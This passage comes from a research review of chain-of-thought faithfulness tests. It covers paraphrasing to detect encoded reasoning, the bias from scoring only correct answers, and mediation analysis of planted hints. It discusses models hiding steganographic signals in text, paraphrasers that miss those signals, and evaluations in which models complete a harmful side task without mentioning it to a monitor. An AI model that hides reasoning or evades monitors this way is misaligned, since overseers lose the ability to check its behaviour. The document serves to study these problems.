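For example, Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time*, gave models finished reasoning and rearranged it before the models answered. In one set-up with 1,500 examples, accuracy was 49.9% without the reasoning, 84.2% with it and 83.5% with its sentences in random order. The highest flip rate that the last two accuracies allow is 32.3%. With that rate, the formula gives an upper limit of 3.1 points on the accuracy lost by shuffling, if we treat the examples as independent. The intact reasoning raised accuracy by 34.3 points, so sentence order accounted for at most about 9% of the net gain.

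Anwar and colleagues define the *usable information* in a text as how much the text improves the best score a given kind of reader can achieve. When the score is accuracy, usable information is measured in percentage points. An upper limit of 2.5 points therefore means that whatever the paraphrase removed had a net value of at most 2.5 points for that model on those questions.

An unchanged score after paraphrasing doesn't limit how many bits the text could be hiding, because the effect on accuracy depends on what the bits encode. In the loan experiment, the accept-or-reject labels depended on the applicant's nationality, which took only two values. With that one bit, a model could reach 100% accuracy, compared with about 70% from the financial details alone. A thousand bits about something else might not raise accuracy at all.

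### Training on paraphrased reasoning

Paraphrasing a reasoning model's text while it works can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to encoding. In an exploratory test, *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do* (Roger, 2025) found that asking a model to divide its thoughts into tagged blocks, with no paraphrasing, lowered its accuracy on the MATH problem set by 7%.

Roger's main experiment avoided this by training on the paraphrases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrased 10,000 correct pieces of mathematical reasoning from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Roger trained one copy of the underlying base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. The two copies had very similar accuracy on MATH, measured over 1,500 answers each. Models trained on empty reasoning, or on counting from 1 to 3,000, did poorly.

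Anthropic repeated the procedure for the Claude Opus 4.6 system card in February 2026, with 11,000 transcripts and a paraphraser that copied fewer long passages. The two trained models performed very similarly on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. Each model made 16 attempts at each of the 30 questions, giving 480 answers. Even if the scores had been identical, the upper limit on the loss could be as high as 5 points for those 30 questions.

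This design measures whether a base model can *learn* to reason equally well from reworded text, which is a slightly different question from whether the original model used its own wording. Anwar and colleagues point out that the base model might fail to learn an encoding from a limited number of examples. Both trained copies would then lack the encoding and score similarly, even if the original model had depended on it.

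Roger also proposed a bound that allows for imperfect paraphrasing. In the discussion below the post, Roger guessed that the paraphrases had broken at least 20% of any link between wording and later reasoning. If so, encoded reasoning would contribute at most five times the observed gap, or about 7 points. This seemed reassuring because reasoning as a whole added more than 50 points.

The 7-point bound is five times an observed gap of about 1.4 points, and it leaves out sampling error. With 1,500 independent answers per model and accuracy near 70%, the upper limit on the gap is about 4.2 points, which raises the bound to 21. That is much less reassuring, though still less than half the benefit of reasoning. Comparing the models problem by problem would probably lower the bound.

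The factor of five also holds only if breaking a fifth of the link removes a fifth of its benefit. If the text carried the same signal in several places, breaking a fifth of them might not reduce the benefit at all.

### Signals that survive, and paraphrasers that repair

Anwar and colleagues tested paraphrasers on text that they knew contained a signal. They trained a model to convey the applicant's nationality in loan summaries without stating it, in six different ways, and to use the signal when deciding on the loan. A mild paraphraser, with instructions adapted from Roger's, and an aggressive one then reworded the summaries. The table gives the model's accuracy:

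| Where the signal was | Original | Mild paraphrase | Aggressive paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first method | 100% | 100% | 61% |
| Formatting, second method | 100% | 96% | 74% |
| Wording, first method | 100% | 84% | 38% |
| Wording, second method | 100% | 50% | 52% |
| Meaning, first method | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Meaning, second method | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The mild paraphraser fully removed only one of the six signals. For three others, accuracy did not change, although each signal contributed about 30 points. A larger sample would only have increased confidence in the wrong conclusion.

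The two signals carried in the meaning are a special case because a good paraphrase should keep them. For example, a summary that describes the same facts more harshly for one group carries its signal in what it openly says. Paraphrasing still tests whether the exact wording matters, but an unchanged score could mislead an overseer who takes it as evidence that the text hides nothing.

These signals were also planted. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that encodings that arise during ordinary training may be messier and easier to destroy, and that mathematical reasoning may offer fewer places to put them. Their experiment shows that paraphrasing can miss a signal, but not how often it would.

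A paraphrase can also preserve ordinary vocabulary. When Wang and Wei shuffled all the words of the reasoning, accuracy was still 69.6%, so the shuffled words kept more than half of the reasoning's benefit. A paraphraser that keeps the main terms may therefore preserve much of what the model uses, even if it rewrites every sentence.

More aggressive rewriting removes more of the signal but also damages more of the content. A language model judged 100 summaries for each method and found that the aggressive paraphraser had degraded the content of 12% to 24% of them, compared with 0% to 6% for the mild one. A drop in accuracy after aggressive rewriting could therefore come from lost content instead of lost encoding.

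Paraphrasers can also improve the text. If the model's reasoning on the TV question said that 0.24 × 0.3 = 0.72, a capable paraphraser might correct this to 0.072 without seeing the question. Suppose losing the original wording lowers accuracy by 4 points and such repairs raise it by 4. Accuracy won't change, and the upper limit will approach zero as the sample grows. To bound the value of the wording, a researcher has to estimate the gain from repairs and add it to the measured drop. One way to estimate it, perhaps, is to paraphrase text with known mistakes and measure how much accuracy improves.

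Other changes are harder to classify. In one of Roger's examples, the model correctly calculated that csc 330° is −2 and then wrote that it would double-check. The paraphrase added "This is wrong" before the check, which changed the content but not the calculation.

Anwar and colleagues instead compare two readers of the same unaltered text, the model that may be able to read the code and a similar model that can't. The difference in usable information between them is the *steganographic gap*. The gap was 27 to 52 points for the six planted signals, so it detected all of them. But a gap can also appear because the second reader is less capable or less familiar with the style. In one case, asking the second reader to rewrite the summary in its own style before deciding raised its accuracy from 48% to 65%, which removed about a third of the gap. The method also depends on choosing a question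 that the hidden information helps to answer.

### Strange text is not necessarily encoded text

Some reasoning models write reasoning that people can't follow. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, examined 14 models and found that DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero and Alibaba's QwQ often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their reasoning, then gave coherent final answers. Claude models were more legible. The R1 result may depend on how the provider serves the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* describes a rerun of Jose's code with a different provider, and a commenter on that post reports difficulty reproducing the result.

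More capable models' reasoning may be harder to follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) studied 90,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models and found that the best-performing models wrote some of the text least legible to weaker models.

None of this shows that the odd wording is useful. A commenter on *The unintelligibility is ours* discusses a phrase from OpenAI's o3, "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and suspects that the model's language drifted because nothing in training kept it close to ordinary English. The repeated "disclaim" makes it seem unlikely that the phrase is an efficient code. Paraphrasing could help settle such cases, but a paraphraser can't preserve the content of a passage it can't understand.

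### Computation that never enters the text

Even with a perfect paraphraser and unlimited data, a paraphrase test could not show whether the network computes the answer directly from the question, because that computation would happen with either version of the text. The paraphrase also has roughly as many tokens as the original, so the network can still do unstated computation at those positions.

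Rewording a model's reasoning cannot expose a plan that the model left out of it. Besides the paraphrase test, the Opus 4.6 system card reports an evaluation that instructed the model to complete a harmful side task without alerting a monitor. Opus 4.5 mentioned the side task in its reasoning 74% of the time, compared with 26% for Opus 4.6.

In April 2026, Anthropic reported the same paraphrase test for Claude Mythos Preview and judged that encoded reasoning was probably absent. It warned that this did not mean the model always wrote down what a monitor would need to know. In the side-task evaluation, when the model had a large reasoning budget, its text stayed on the main task and didn't explicitly name the side task. The model completed the side task undetected in only about 4–5% of attempts, but that was the highest rate Anthropic had measured in this setting.

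## Scoring only correct answers

Researchers who edit a model's chain of thought often keep only the questions that the model first answered correctly, so that they can blame later errors on the edit. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) dropped wrong answers for a related reason. They were looking for illogical leaps in solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and wanted to find unfaithful reasoning, not just mistakes.

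But the filter also changes which questions the score covers. Qwen 72B solved 41 of 215 Putnam problems and DeepSeek-R1 solved 172, so their scores cover 19% and 80% of the problems, respectively.

In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Yueer Pan and Yuexi Pan reviewed 18 papers and found correct-only scoring in the Putnam analysis and in another team's analysis of exam questions. Among the papers that filter differently, one keeps questions on which the model gives the same answer with and without its chain of thought, and another keeps those where adding a hint changes the model's answer to the hinted one. Pan and Pan didn't sample the papers systematically, so the review can't show how common these filters are.

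### The gap between the two scores

Let $C = 1$ when the model's original answer is correct, and let $A = 1$ when its answer changes appropriately after the edit. Each is 0 otherwise.

1. The score on all answers is the average of $A$, written $E[A]$.
2. The score on correct answers is the share of correct runs that also have $A = 1$, which is $E[AC]/P(C=1)$.
3. Subtracting the score on all answers from the score on correct answers gives $$\Delta = \frac{E[AC] - E[A]\,P(C=1)}{P(C=1)} = \frac{\text{Cov}(A,C)}{P(C=1)}.$$

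The covariance in the numerator measures how much more often $A$ and $C$ occur together than they would if they were independent. This follows from algebra alone, so it holds whatever the model is doing internally.

The score on all answers is a weighted average of the score on correct answers, $s_1$, and the score on wrong answers, $s_0$, so the gap can also be written as the share of wrong answers times the difference between these two scores, $$\Delta = P(C=0)\,(s_1 - s_0).$$ If the model gets 10% of questions wrong, excluding wrong answers can't move the score by more than 10 points.

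### Why correct answers may score differently

Pan and Pan's causal model has seven variables: how hard the task is, whether the model has a shortcut to the answer, whether it relies on the written reasoning, whether that reasoning is correct, whether the answer is correct, whether the experimenter makes an edit, and whether the answer then changes appropriately. A gap can arise in two ways.

One way that scoring only correct answers can raise the score is by favoring easier questions. This happens if hard questions make the model less likely to be right and also less likely to respond properly to an edit.

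Scoring only correct answers can also lower measured reliance, because it drops more of the harder questions, where reliance may be higher. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Gemma-2-9B followed an inserted error to a wrong answer in 4% of cases on grade-school mathematics, 22% on exam questions and 41% on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Its ordinary accuracy on those sets was 87%, 75% and 58%. The study started only from correct answers, so we have to assume that the questions the model got wrong would have behaved like the others in the same set. Under that assumption, pooling the three sets and dropping wrong answers lowers measured reliance from 29.9% to 28.2%. This is only an illustration, and the drop is small.

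The other way is through an unseen shortcut, such as a memorised answer, that lets the model be right without using its text. Reliance on the text and a shortcut can both produce a correct answer, which makes correctness a *collider*, a variable with two separate causes. Selecting on a collider can make its causes look related when they aren't. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* gives the example of studies restricted to hospital patients, where two unrelated risk factors can appear negatively associated because a patient who lacks one must be in hospital for some other reason.

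Suppose a model relies on its text in half of all runs and, independently, has a shortcut in half. It answers correctly when either is true and incorrectly otherwise, so it is right in 75% of runs. A test that detected reliance perfectly would find it in 67% of correct answers but 50% of all answers, because scoring only correct answers excludes the runs in which the model neither relied on its text nor had a shortcut.

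If the shortcut works better than the text, the gap turns negative. Suppose the model relies on its text in half the runs, and is right in 60% of those runs and 90% of the others. The score is then 40% on correct answers and 50% overall.

The filter could even reverse the ranking of two models. In one of Pan and Pan's calculations, a model that relies on its text in 45% of runs scores 50% when only its correct answers are counted, while a model that relies on its text in 70% of runs scores 31%. These assumptions are extreme, because they imply that the second model is right on only about 2.5% of runs, compared with 80% for the first. When Pan and Pan raised the chance that reasoning without a shortcut succeeds from 0.1% to 10%, reversals fell from 41% of the cases they tried to 3 in about 40,000.

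### Results on arithmetic problems

To measure the gap, researchers have to score wrong answers too, so they need to know the right answer after each edit. Pan and Pan used chains of arithmetic steps whose answers a program can calculate. In an invented example, the steps are $S_1 = 4 + 9$, $S_2 = S_1 \times 3$ and $S_3 = S_2 - 5$, so the answer is 34. Replacing the second step with "$S_2 = 12$ (given)" changes the answer to 7.

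The model solves the original and edited problems separately, writing new reasoning each time. $A$ therefore records whether it solved the edited problem. A model that did all the arithmetic internally and ignored its own text would also answer 7, so $A$ does not measure reliance on the chain of thought, even though the paper calls the result faithfulness. The experiment still demonstrates well how the filter affects a score.

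| Model | Problems | Right on original | Score, all answers | Score, correct answers | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

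For GLM-5.3, the score was 58.1% on correct answers and 42.9% on wrong ones. Multiplying the 15.2-point difference by the 48.5% of answers that were wrong gives the 7.4-point gap.

A given model's odds of solving the edited problem were 1.70 times as high when it had solved the original (odds ratio pooled across the four models). Most of the evidence comes from GLM-5.3, but the association remains significant without it ($p = 0.025$).

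To estimate how much of the gap comes from problem difficulty, Pan and Pan grouped the problems by the number of operations that an edit could change. Differences between these groups account for 42.8% of GLM-5.3's gap, or about 3.1 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the share is 21.9%, but the interval runs from below zero to above 100%, so we can learn very little from that estimate.

The number of operations is only a rough guide to difficulty. GLM-5.3 solved 92% of the edited problems with one operation, 32% of those with seven and 55% of those with eleven. Grouping its problems by how far the edit moved the answer, instead of by number of operations, accounts for 26.6% of the gap. Difficulty may also explain some of the rest, because the original and edited problems share many steps, and a calculation that the model tends to get wrong could make it fail both.

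Adjusting for the number of operations did not correct the filtered score either. Pan and Pan gave more weight to correct answers on the kinds of problem that the model usually got wrong, as a researcher might do if the wrong answers were unavailable. This lowered GLM-5.3's score from 58.1% to between 55.5% and 56.4%, depending on the method, but the score on all answers was 50.7%.

Pan and Pan detected no shortcut use in the main runs, so those runs did not test the shortcut explanation. They don't rule shortcuts out either, because the detector could miss a model that silently used a correct suggestion, and 72% of the suggested answers planted in the problems were correct. In separate trials, Pan and Pan told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro used it in all 12 cases, and scoring only correct answers would have excluded all of them. These trials show that models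 can take a shortcut when told to, but not that shortcuts contributed to the 7.4 points.

The direction of the gap may also depend on what researchers mean by faithfulness. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people label reasoning from four models. They judged the reasoning faithful in 605 of 790 chains with correct answers and 189 of 393 with wrong answers. The faithful share was therefore 76.6% for correct answers and 67.1% for all answers, a gap of 9.5 points. But *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026), which uses automatic measures, found no consistent association between unfaithfulness and correctness across datasets and models. With those measures, scoring only correct answers might make little difference or lower the score.

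### Bounds when the wrong answers have no score

Outside arithmetic, there is often no program to calculate the right answer to an edited problem, and a published study may report only its correct answers. We can still bound the overall score. If $p$ is the share of answers that were correct, the overall score is $p s_1 + (1-p)s_0$. The unknown $s_0$ must lie between 0 and 1, so $$p s_1 \;\le\; \text{overall score} \;\le\; p s_1 + (1-p).$$

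Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly and scores 0.80 on those. Its overall score is at least $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$ and at most $0.56 + 0.30 = 0.86$. The filtered score of 0.80 could therefore be too high by up to 0.24 or too low by up to 0.06.

*Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) traces this *worst-case bound* to a 1989 paper by the economist Charles Manski. In Manski's example, a researcher wants to know what share of people who are homeless today will have a home in six months, but can find only some of them again. Interviewing more people doesn't narrow the range of possible answers, because more of them will go missing too, and the range is always as wide as the share who are missing. For the Putnam analysis, the range would be 20 percentage points wide for DeepSeek-R1 and 81 for Qwen 72B.

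As a check, GLM-5.3's correct answers alone bound its overall score between 30% and 78%. The actual score of 50.7% falls within that range, but the range is too wide to be much use.

Grouping questions by difficulty doesn't help here, although it narrowed the bounds for truncation. Each group's range is as wide as its own share of wrong answers, and these widths average back to the original 30 points. Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the model would score on the questions it got wrong:

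| Assumption about the wrong answers | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.56 to 0.86 |
| They score no higher than the correct answers | 0.56 to 0.80 |
| They score no higher, and at most 0.28 lower | 0.72 to 0.80 |
| They score the same | 0.80 |

A researcher who reports 0.80 as the overall score is making the last row's assumption, usually without saying so. Statisticians call it *missing at random*. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that it is rarely believable outside ideal randomised experiments, and GLM-5.3's results contradict it. The second row's assumption is more plausible, but it could be wrong if a model relies more on its text when questions are hard.

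The third row limits how far the two groups may differ, an approach that *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) develops for other kinds of selectively observed data. The limit of 0.28 is the difference in the labels that Shen and colleagues collected. Using GLM-5.3's difference of 0.15 instead would raise the lower end to about 0.755. Neither limit is necessarily right for another model or test, but readers can compare their own assumptions with them.

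Manski also describes combining bounds from several groups that share the same average outcome. Suppose that with a different prompt the model answers 60% of the same questions correctly and scores 0.50 on those, so its overall score is between 0.30 and 0.70. If the prompt doesn't affect the overall score, the score must lie in both ranges, between 0.56 and 0.70. But a prompt that changes accuracy may well change reliance too. Stronger assumptions give narrower but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

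*Bounding Bias Due to Selection* (Smith and VanderWeele, 2018) bounds selection bias using the strength of the links between the unseen factors that cause it and the variables in the study. The *selection E-value* is how strong those links must be to explain away an effect, assuming they are all equally strong (*SelectionBias*, 2023). For a single score between 0 and 1, the worst-case bound is simpler because the researcher already knows what share of the answers is missing and doesn't have to judge the strength of anything unseen.

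Scoring a random sample of the wrong answers is better where possible. If 50 out of 100 sampled wrong answers responded appropriately to the edit, the overall score in the example would be about 0.71, with an error of about 0.03 either way from sampling the wrong answers. This narrows the range far more than the second row of the table does, and requires no assumption about difficulty or shortcuts.

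### What remains after scoring every answer

Pan and Pan recommend scoring every answer whenever the edited problem has a known solution. This removes all selection on correctness, whether difficulty or a shortcut caused it.

Scores on wrong answers can be hard to interpret, however. Across the four models, 38–51% of runs with a wrong original answer counted as responding appropriately to the edit. Pan and Pan note that some of these may reflect partial use of the reasoning and others may be coincidence. In the arithmetic example, an edit that supplies $S_2$ also removes the need for the multiplication that the model may have got wrong.

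GLM-5.3 gave no readable answer to 72 of the 1,000 edited problems, and Pan and Pan counted these as failures. If all 72 could have been successes, the worst-case bound puts the overall score between 50.7% and 57.9%. The model had got the original version of 41 of these problems wrong, so the gap could be anywhere from 3.3 to 10.3 points, which is positive in every case.

Scoring every answer also doesn't fix a badly chosen edit. In the corruption test on grade-school problems, it would not have separated the reasoning from the answer line. Nor can it make accuracy on an edited problem show whether the model relied on the text. On a set of logic circuits, GLM-5.3 scored 99.5% on both the original and the edited versions. There were so few wrong answers that filtering them out made no difference, but a model that computed every circuit internally could have earned the same score.

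## Planted hints: direct effects and effects through the text

In another common test, researchers plant a hint in the prompt, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (D). If the model switches its answer to (D) but its chain of thought doesn't acknowledge the hint, they usually call the reasoning unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a hint can change the reasoning without appearing in it.

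In one of Zaman and Srivastava's questions, the model has to choose what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model wrote that the path must be complete and chose "closed". With a hint in the prompt's metadata, it wrote that the path must be "unobstructed" and chose "open". It never mentioned the metadata. Perhaps the word "unobstructed" led the model to the wrong answer, in which case the text carried the hint's influence. Or the metadata may have settled the answer, and the text only justified it. To distinguish these cases, they used *causal mediation analysis*, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a mediator from the part that doesn't.

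### Hints that the text leaves out

They used three kinds of hint, each pointing to an answer that the model had not chosen without it. These are the results for gemma-3-4b, a small Google model, on 2,376 questions from ARC (Easy):

| Hint | Form | Answers switched to the hint | Switched without acknowledging it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | a sentence giving a Stanford professor's opinion | 1,427 | 1,181 |
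| Metadata | XML that contains the answer | 2,282 | 2,272 |
| Black Squares | squares beside the right options in four worked examples and beside the suggested option | 69 | 69 |

Two small Llama models left the hint out at least as often. Qwen-3-32B, a larger reasoning model, acknowledged it more often, but on OpenBookQA it still left out the Professor hint in 55 of 84 switched answers.

These counts come from another language model, gpt-oss-20b, acting as a judge. Zaman and Srivastava compared its answers with their own hand annotations of 100 cases. Its accuracy was 80%, its precision was 36% (the share of its reported acknowledgements that were real) and its recall was 31% (the share of real acknowledgements that it found). These figures imply that the annotators found 16 acknowledgements and the judge reported 14, of which only 5 were real. A judge that always answered "no acknowledgement"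 would have been right 84 times. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, was right 87 times but found only 4 of the 16.

The judge is more reliable on the texts that matter most here, those it classed as silent about the hint. The annotators agreed with it on 75 of these 86 texts. Zaman and Srivastava also repeated two other faithfulness tests using only texts with no hint-related words, and the results barely changed.

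Some disagreement comes from what counts as acknowledgement. Every chain of thought that Qwen-3-32B wrote on OpenBookQA under the Professor hint contained hint-related words, including the 55 that the judge marked as unfaithful. The judge required the text to say that the hint had influenced the answer. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, found the same problem in 10,276 texts from 12 models. For hints that appeal to someone's opinion, one classifier found acknowledgement in 97% of cases and another in 54%, largely because the second checked whether the hint had served as a reason.

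Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They sampled 128 chains of thought per question and estimated the chance that at least one of $k$ samples would acknowledge the hint. For gemma-3-4b under the Professor hint, this chance rose to nearly 90% at $k = 16$. Random acknowledgement would also produce a steady rise, although they say it would not. If each sample had an independent 13% chance of acknowledging the hint, the chance for 16 samples would be $1 - 0.87^{16} \approx 0.89$. At that rate, someone who reads a single run would see an acknowledgement only 13% of the time.

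### Two effects and a remainder

Let $x$ be the prompt without the hint and $x_h$ the prompt with it. The model writes the text $c$ in response to the first and $c_h$ in response to the second. Let $p_h$ be the probability that it gives the hinted answer after reading a particular prompt and text. Zaman and Srivastava define the *natural direct effect* as the change from adding the hint to the prompt while keeping the original text, $$\text{NDE} = E[\,p_h(x_h, c) - p_h(x, c)\,],$$ and the *natural indirect effect* as the change from swapping in the hinted text while keeping the original prompt, $$\text{NIE} = E[\,p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\,].$$

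In the electrical example, the indirect effect is how much more likely the model is to answer "open" after the "unobstructed" text than after its original text, with no metadata in the prompt either time.

Suppose the hinted answer has these probabilities:

| | Text written without the hint | Text written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.40 | 0.80 |

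The direct effect is $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$, and the indirect effect is $0.35 - 0.10 = 0.25$. In ordinary use, the hint changes both the prompt and the text, so its total effect is $0.80 - 0.10 = 0.70$. The direct and indirect effects add up to 0.55, and the remaining 0.15 arises only when the hint and the hinted text occur together.

With the definitions above, $0.25/0.70$, or 36%, of the hint's effect went through the text. We could instead start with the hint in the prompt and calculate how much the hinted text adds, which is $0.80 - 0.40 = 0.40$, or 57% of the effect. This second calculation counts the 0.15 as part of the text's effect. Both calculations are valid. The hinted text alone would produce 36% of the effect, while replacing the hinted text but leaving the hint in place would remove 57% of it. An overseer who can rewrite a model's reasoning but can't remove every misleading hint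 would care more about the second figure.

Statisticians use the name "natural indirect effect" (NIE) for both versions. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (Lindmark, de Luna and Eriksson, 2017) uses it for the second, which is 0.40 here, and calls the first, 0.25, the "pure" indirect effect. With the second version, the direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026), which studies effects inside language models, has a footnote explaining which author's "NIE" corresponds to which quantity.

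The remainder can also be negative. Suppose the hint alone and the hinted text alone would each raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.80, and both together would raise it to 0.85. The direct and indirect effects are each 0.70, but the total effect is 0.75. When the prompt already contains the hint, the hinted text adds only 0.05. The "share mediated" could therefore be 93% or 7%, depending on whether the text's effect is measured without or with the hint in the prompt, so a study should report all four probabilities.

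### Results by hint type

Under the Professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three small models on every set of questions, so text that didn't mention the hint still made the hinted answer more likely. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for gemma-3-4b on two sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B on two sets.

The direct effect was usually larger under the Metadata hint, and the indirect effect under Black Squares. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that metadata reveals the answer, so the model uses the text only to justify it, whereas the squares are subtle enough that the model works out its answer in the text. That is plausible, but the hints also switched very different numbers of answers. For gemma-3-4b on ARC (Easy), metadata switched 96% of the answers and the squares switched 3%. If the squares mainly work on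 questions where the model was already unsure, the difference in effects may come partly from the questions.

Zaman and Srivastava also conclude that the text can lower the probability of the other options, not just raise that of the hinted one, because its effects on the two differ. But the probabilities of all next tokens add up to one, so the two effects can differ only if some probability moves to or from tokens that aren't answer letters. The difference may therefore reflect answer formatting more than reasoning against the other options.

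Among the larger models, Llama-3.3-70B had non-zero indirect effects on both sets tested. Qwen-3-32B's indirect effect under the Metadata hint was negative on both sets, so the hinted text made the hinted answer *less* likely when the prompt contained no hint. Zaman and Srivastava suggest that a reasoning model's text may suppress the hint's influence.

The negative sign is weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. The model had originally preferred another answer, so the hinted answer usually started with a low probability that could not fall much. The indirect effect also doesn't measure what the text does when the hint is present. Suppose the probability of the hinted answer is 0.05 with neither the hint nor the hinted text, 0.60 with only the hint, 0.02 with only the hinted text, and 0.90 with both. The indirect effect is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, but the text raises the probability by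 0.30 when the hint is in the prompt. Showing that the text suppresses the hinted answer in ordinary use would require evidence that it lowers the probability in the hinted prompt too.

### Independence across incompatible worlds

Medical researchers can rarely measure the four probabilities directly. Breum, Didelez and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds for causal mediation effects*, analyse data from a trial that randomly assigned infants to eat or avoid peanuts. Eating peanuts reduced the risk of peanut allergy from 13.7% to 1.9% among the 530 infants in the analysis. The researchers ask how much of this reduction went through a change in the infants' antibodies.

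To find the direct effect, they need the allergy rate among infants who avoid peanuts but have the antibodies they would have had if they had eaten peanuts. No infant can both avoid peanuts and eat them. Even a trial that could set antibody levels at will would not solve this problem, as an invented case shows.

Suppose half the infants would have high antibody levels if they ate peanuts, and half would have low levels. A trial makes all of them avoid peanuts and assigns their antibody levels at random. Half of those assigned a high level develop an allergy, as do half of those assigned a low level. We can't tell from these results what the allergy rate would be if each infant avoided peanuts but had the level it would have had from eating them. The rate would be 50% if the infants' reactions were unrelated to those levels. It would be 100% if the infants who react to a high level were exactly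 those who would have had a high level, and the infants who react to a low level were exactly those who would have had a low one. It would be 0% if the matching were reversed.

Researchers get 50% by assuming *cross-world independence*, which means that the outcome a person would have with treatment $a$ and mediator value $m$, written $Y(a, m)$, is independent of the mediator value they would have under a different treatment, $M(a')$. In *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding*, Ding and VanderWeele (2016) call this assumption "fundamentally untestable", because randomising both the treatment and the mediator would not guarantee it.

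With a language model, the experimenter can save the text that the model wrote without the hint and put it after the prompt with the hint. By the fixed-prompt argument, nothing else carries over from the run that produced the text. We need the average $$E_{c \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}[\,p_h(x_h, c)\,].$$ To estimate it, the experimenter samples texts from the unhinted prompt, pairs each with the hinted prompt for the same question, and averages the probability of the hinted answer. Cross-world independence holds by design, since the random draws that produced the text are independent of the draw that selects the answer.

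Breum and colleagues also study *separable effects*, which require splitting a treatment into one component that acts only through the mediator and another that acts only directly. A trial with four groups, one for each combination of components, could test the assumptions. It is hard to see how to split a peanut this way, but a language model can be shown one prompt while it writes and another when it answers. The four groups are then the four cells in the table above.

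### What the pairing leaves in doubt

A model might almost never write the hinted text without the hint. If the text has 50 tokens and each is half as likely without the hint, the whole text is about $10^{15}$ times less likely. The experiment still measures how the model responds to that pair of prompt and text, but we may learn little about ordinary runs from the response. Experimenters can check for this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the text with and without the hint.

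Models can also follow supplied reasoning that is wrong. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) took reasoning on arithmetic problems from one stage of a model's training and supplied it to the model at that stage and a later one. On ten problems, the supplied reasoning was wrong, but the model at both stages could answer correctly without it. On all ten, the model gave the wrong answer reached in the text. An indirect effect may therefore include a general tendency to follow supplied text, even on questions where the model would normally have relied on internal computation.

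Most of the hinted texts that Zaman and Srivastava print end by naming the hinted answer. If the model can read that sentence, part of the indirect effect may be copying, as in the corruption test on grade-school problems. Macar and colleagues used a design that can avoid this. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B a hinted question, moved only the first part of its reasoning to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations from each cut point. They varied the cut point to see where the hint's influence entered the text. They used 40 questions on which the hint worked, with one hand-picked text for each.

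The "direct" effect includes more than a jump from prompt to answer, because when the model reads old text after a new prompt, the hint can affect its internal states at every token of that text. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) studied this hidden computation in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, using stories about moral conflicts. When they added a user's suggestion that the story's author was in the wrong, Gemma-4-E4B acknowledged the suggestion in only 4 of 500 responses and a small DeepSeek model did so in 113 of 500.

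They then kept each response fixed and changed only the prompt. In Gemma, replacing the internal activations at line breaks and indents in the response closed about 11% of the gap between the next-token probabilities under the two prompts. Also replacing the activations at the question closed 16%. Some of the suggestion's influence therefore passed through positions in the response even though its words stayed the same. Mediation analysis of the text counts this influence as a direct effect.

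### Bounds when nobody can pair the prompt and text

Outsiders can add a hint to a commercial model's prompt, but they often can't choose the model's reasoning text. They can then only compare runs with and without the hint. To do so, they have to sort the reasoning texts into types, because two runs rarely produce the same words.

Suppose a researcher adds the hint at random and records whether each text argues for the hinted answer:

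| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Texts that argue for the hinted answer | 10% | 90% |
| Hinted answer after such a text | not needed | 85% |
| Hinted answer after any other text | not needed | 35% |
| Hinted answer overall | 10% | 80% |

The missing quantity, $Q$, is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer when the prompt contains the hint but the text is of the type the model would have written without the hint. If no hidden factor affects both the text and the answer, and cross-world independence holds, then $Q = 0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90 \times 0.35 = 0.40$. The direct effect is $0.40 - 0.10 = 0.30$, as before.

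James Robins and Thomas Richardson published bounds in 2010 that drop cross-world independence but still assume that there is no hidden common cause. Breum and colleagues show that they are Fréchet bounds, like those for truncation:

1. $Q$ is the sum of two joint probabilities, one for each type of text. In each, the model would write that type without the hint and would give the hinted answer after that type with the hint.
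2. For texts that argue for the hinted answer, the separate probabilities are 0.10 and 0.85. They add up to less than 1, so the two events need not overlap, and the joint probability lies between 0 and 0.10.
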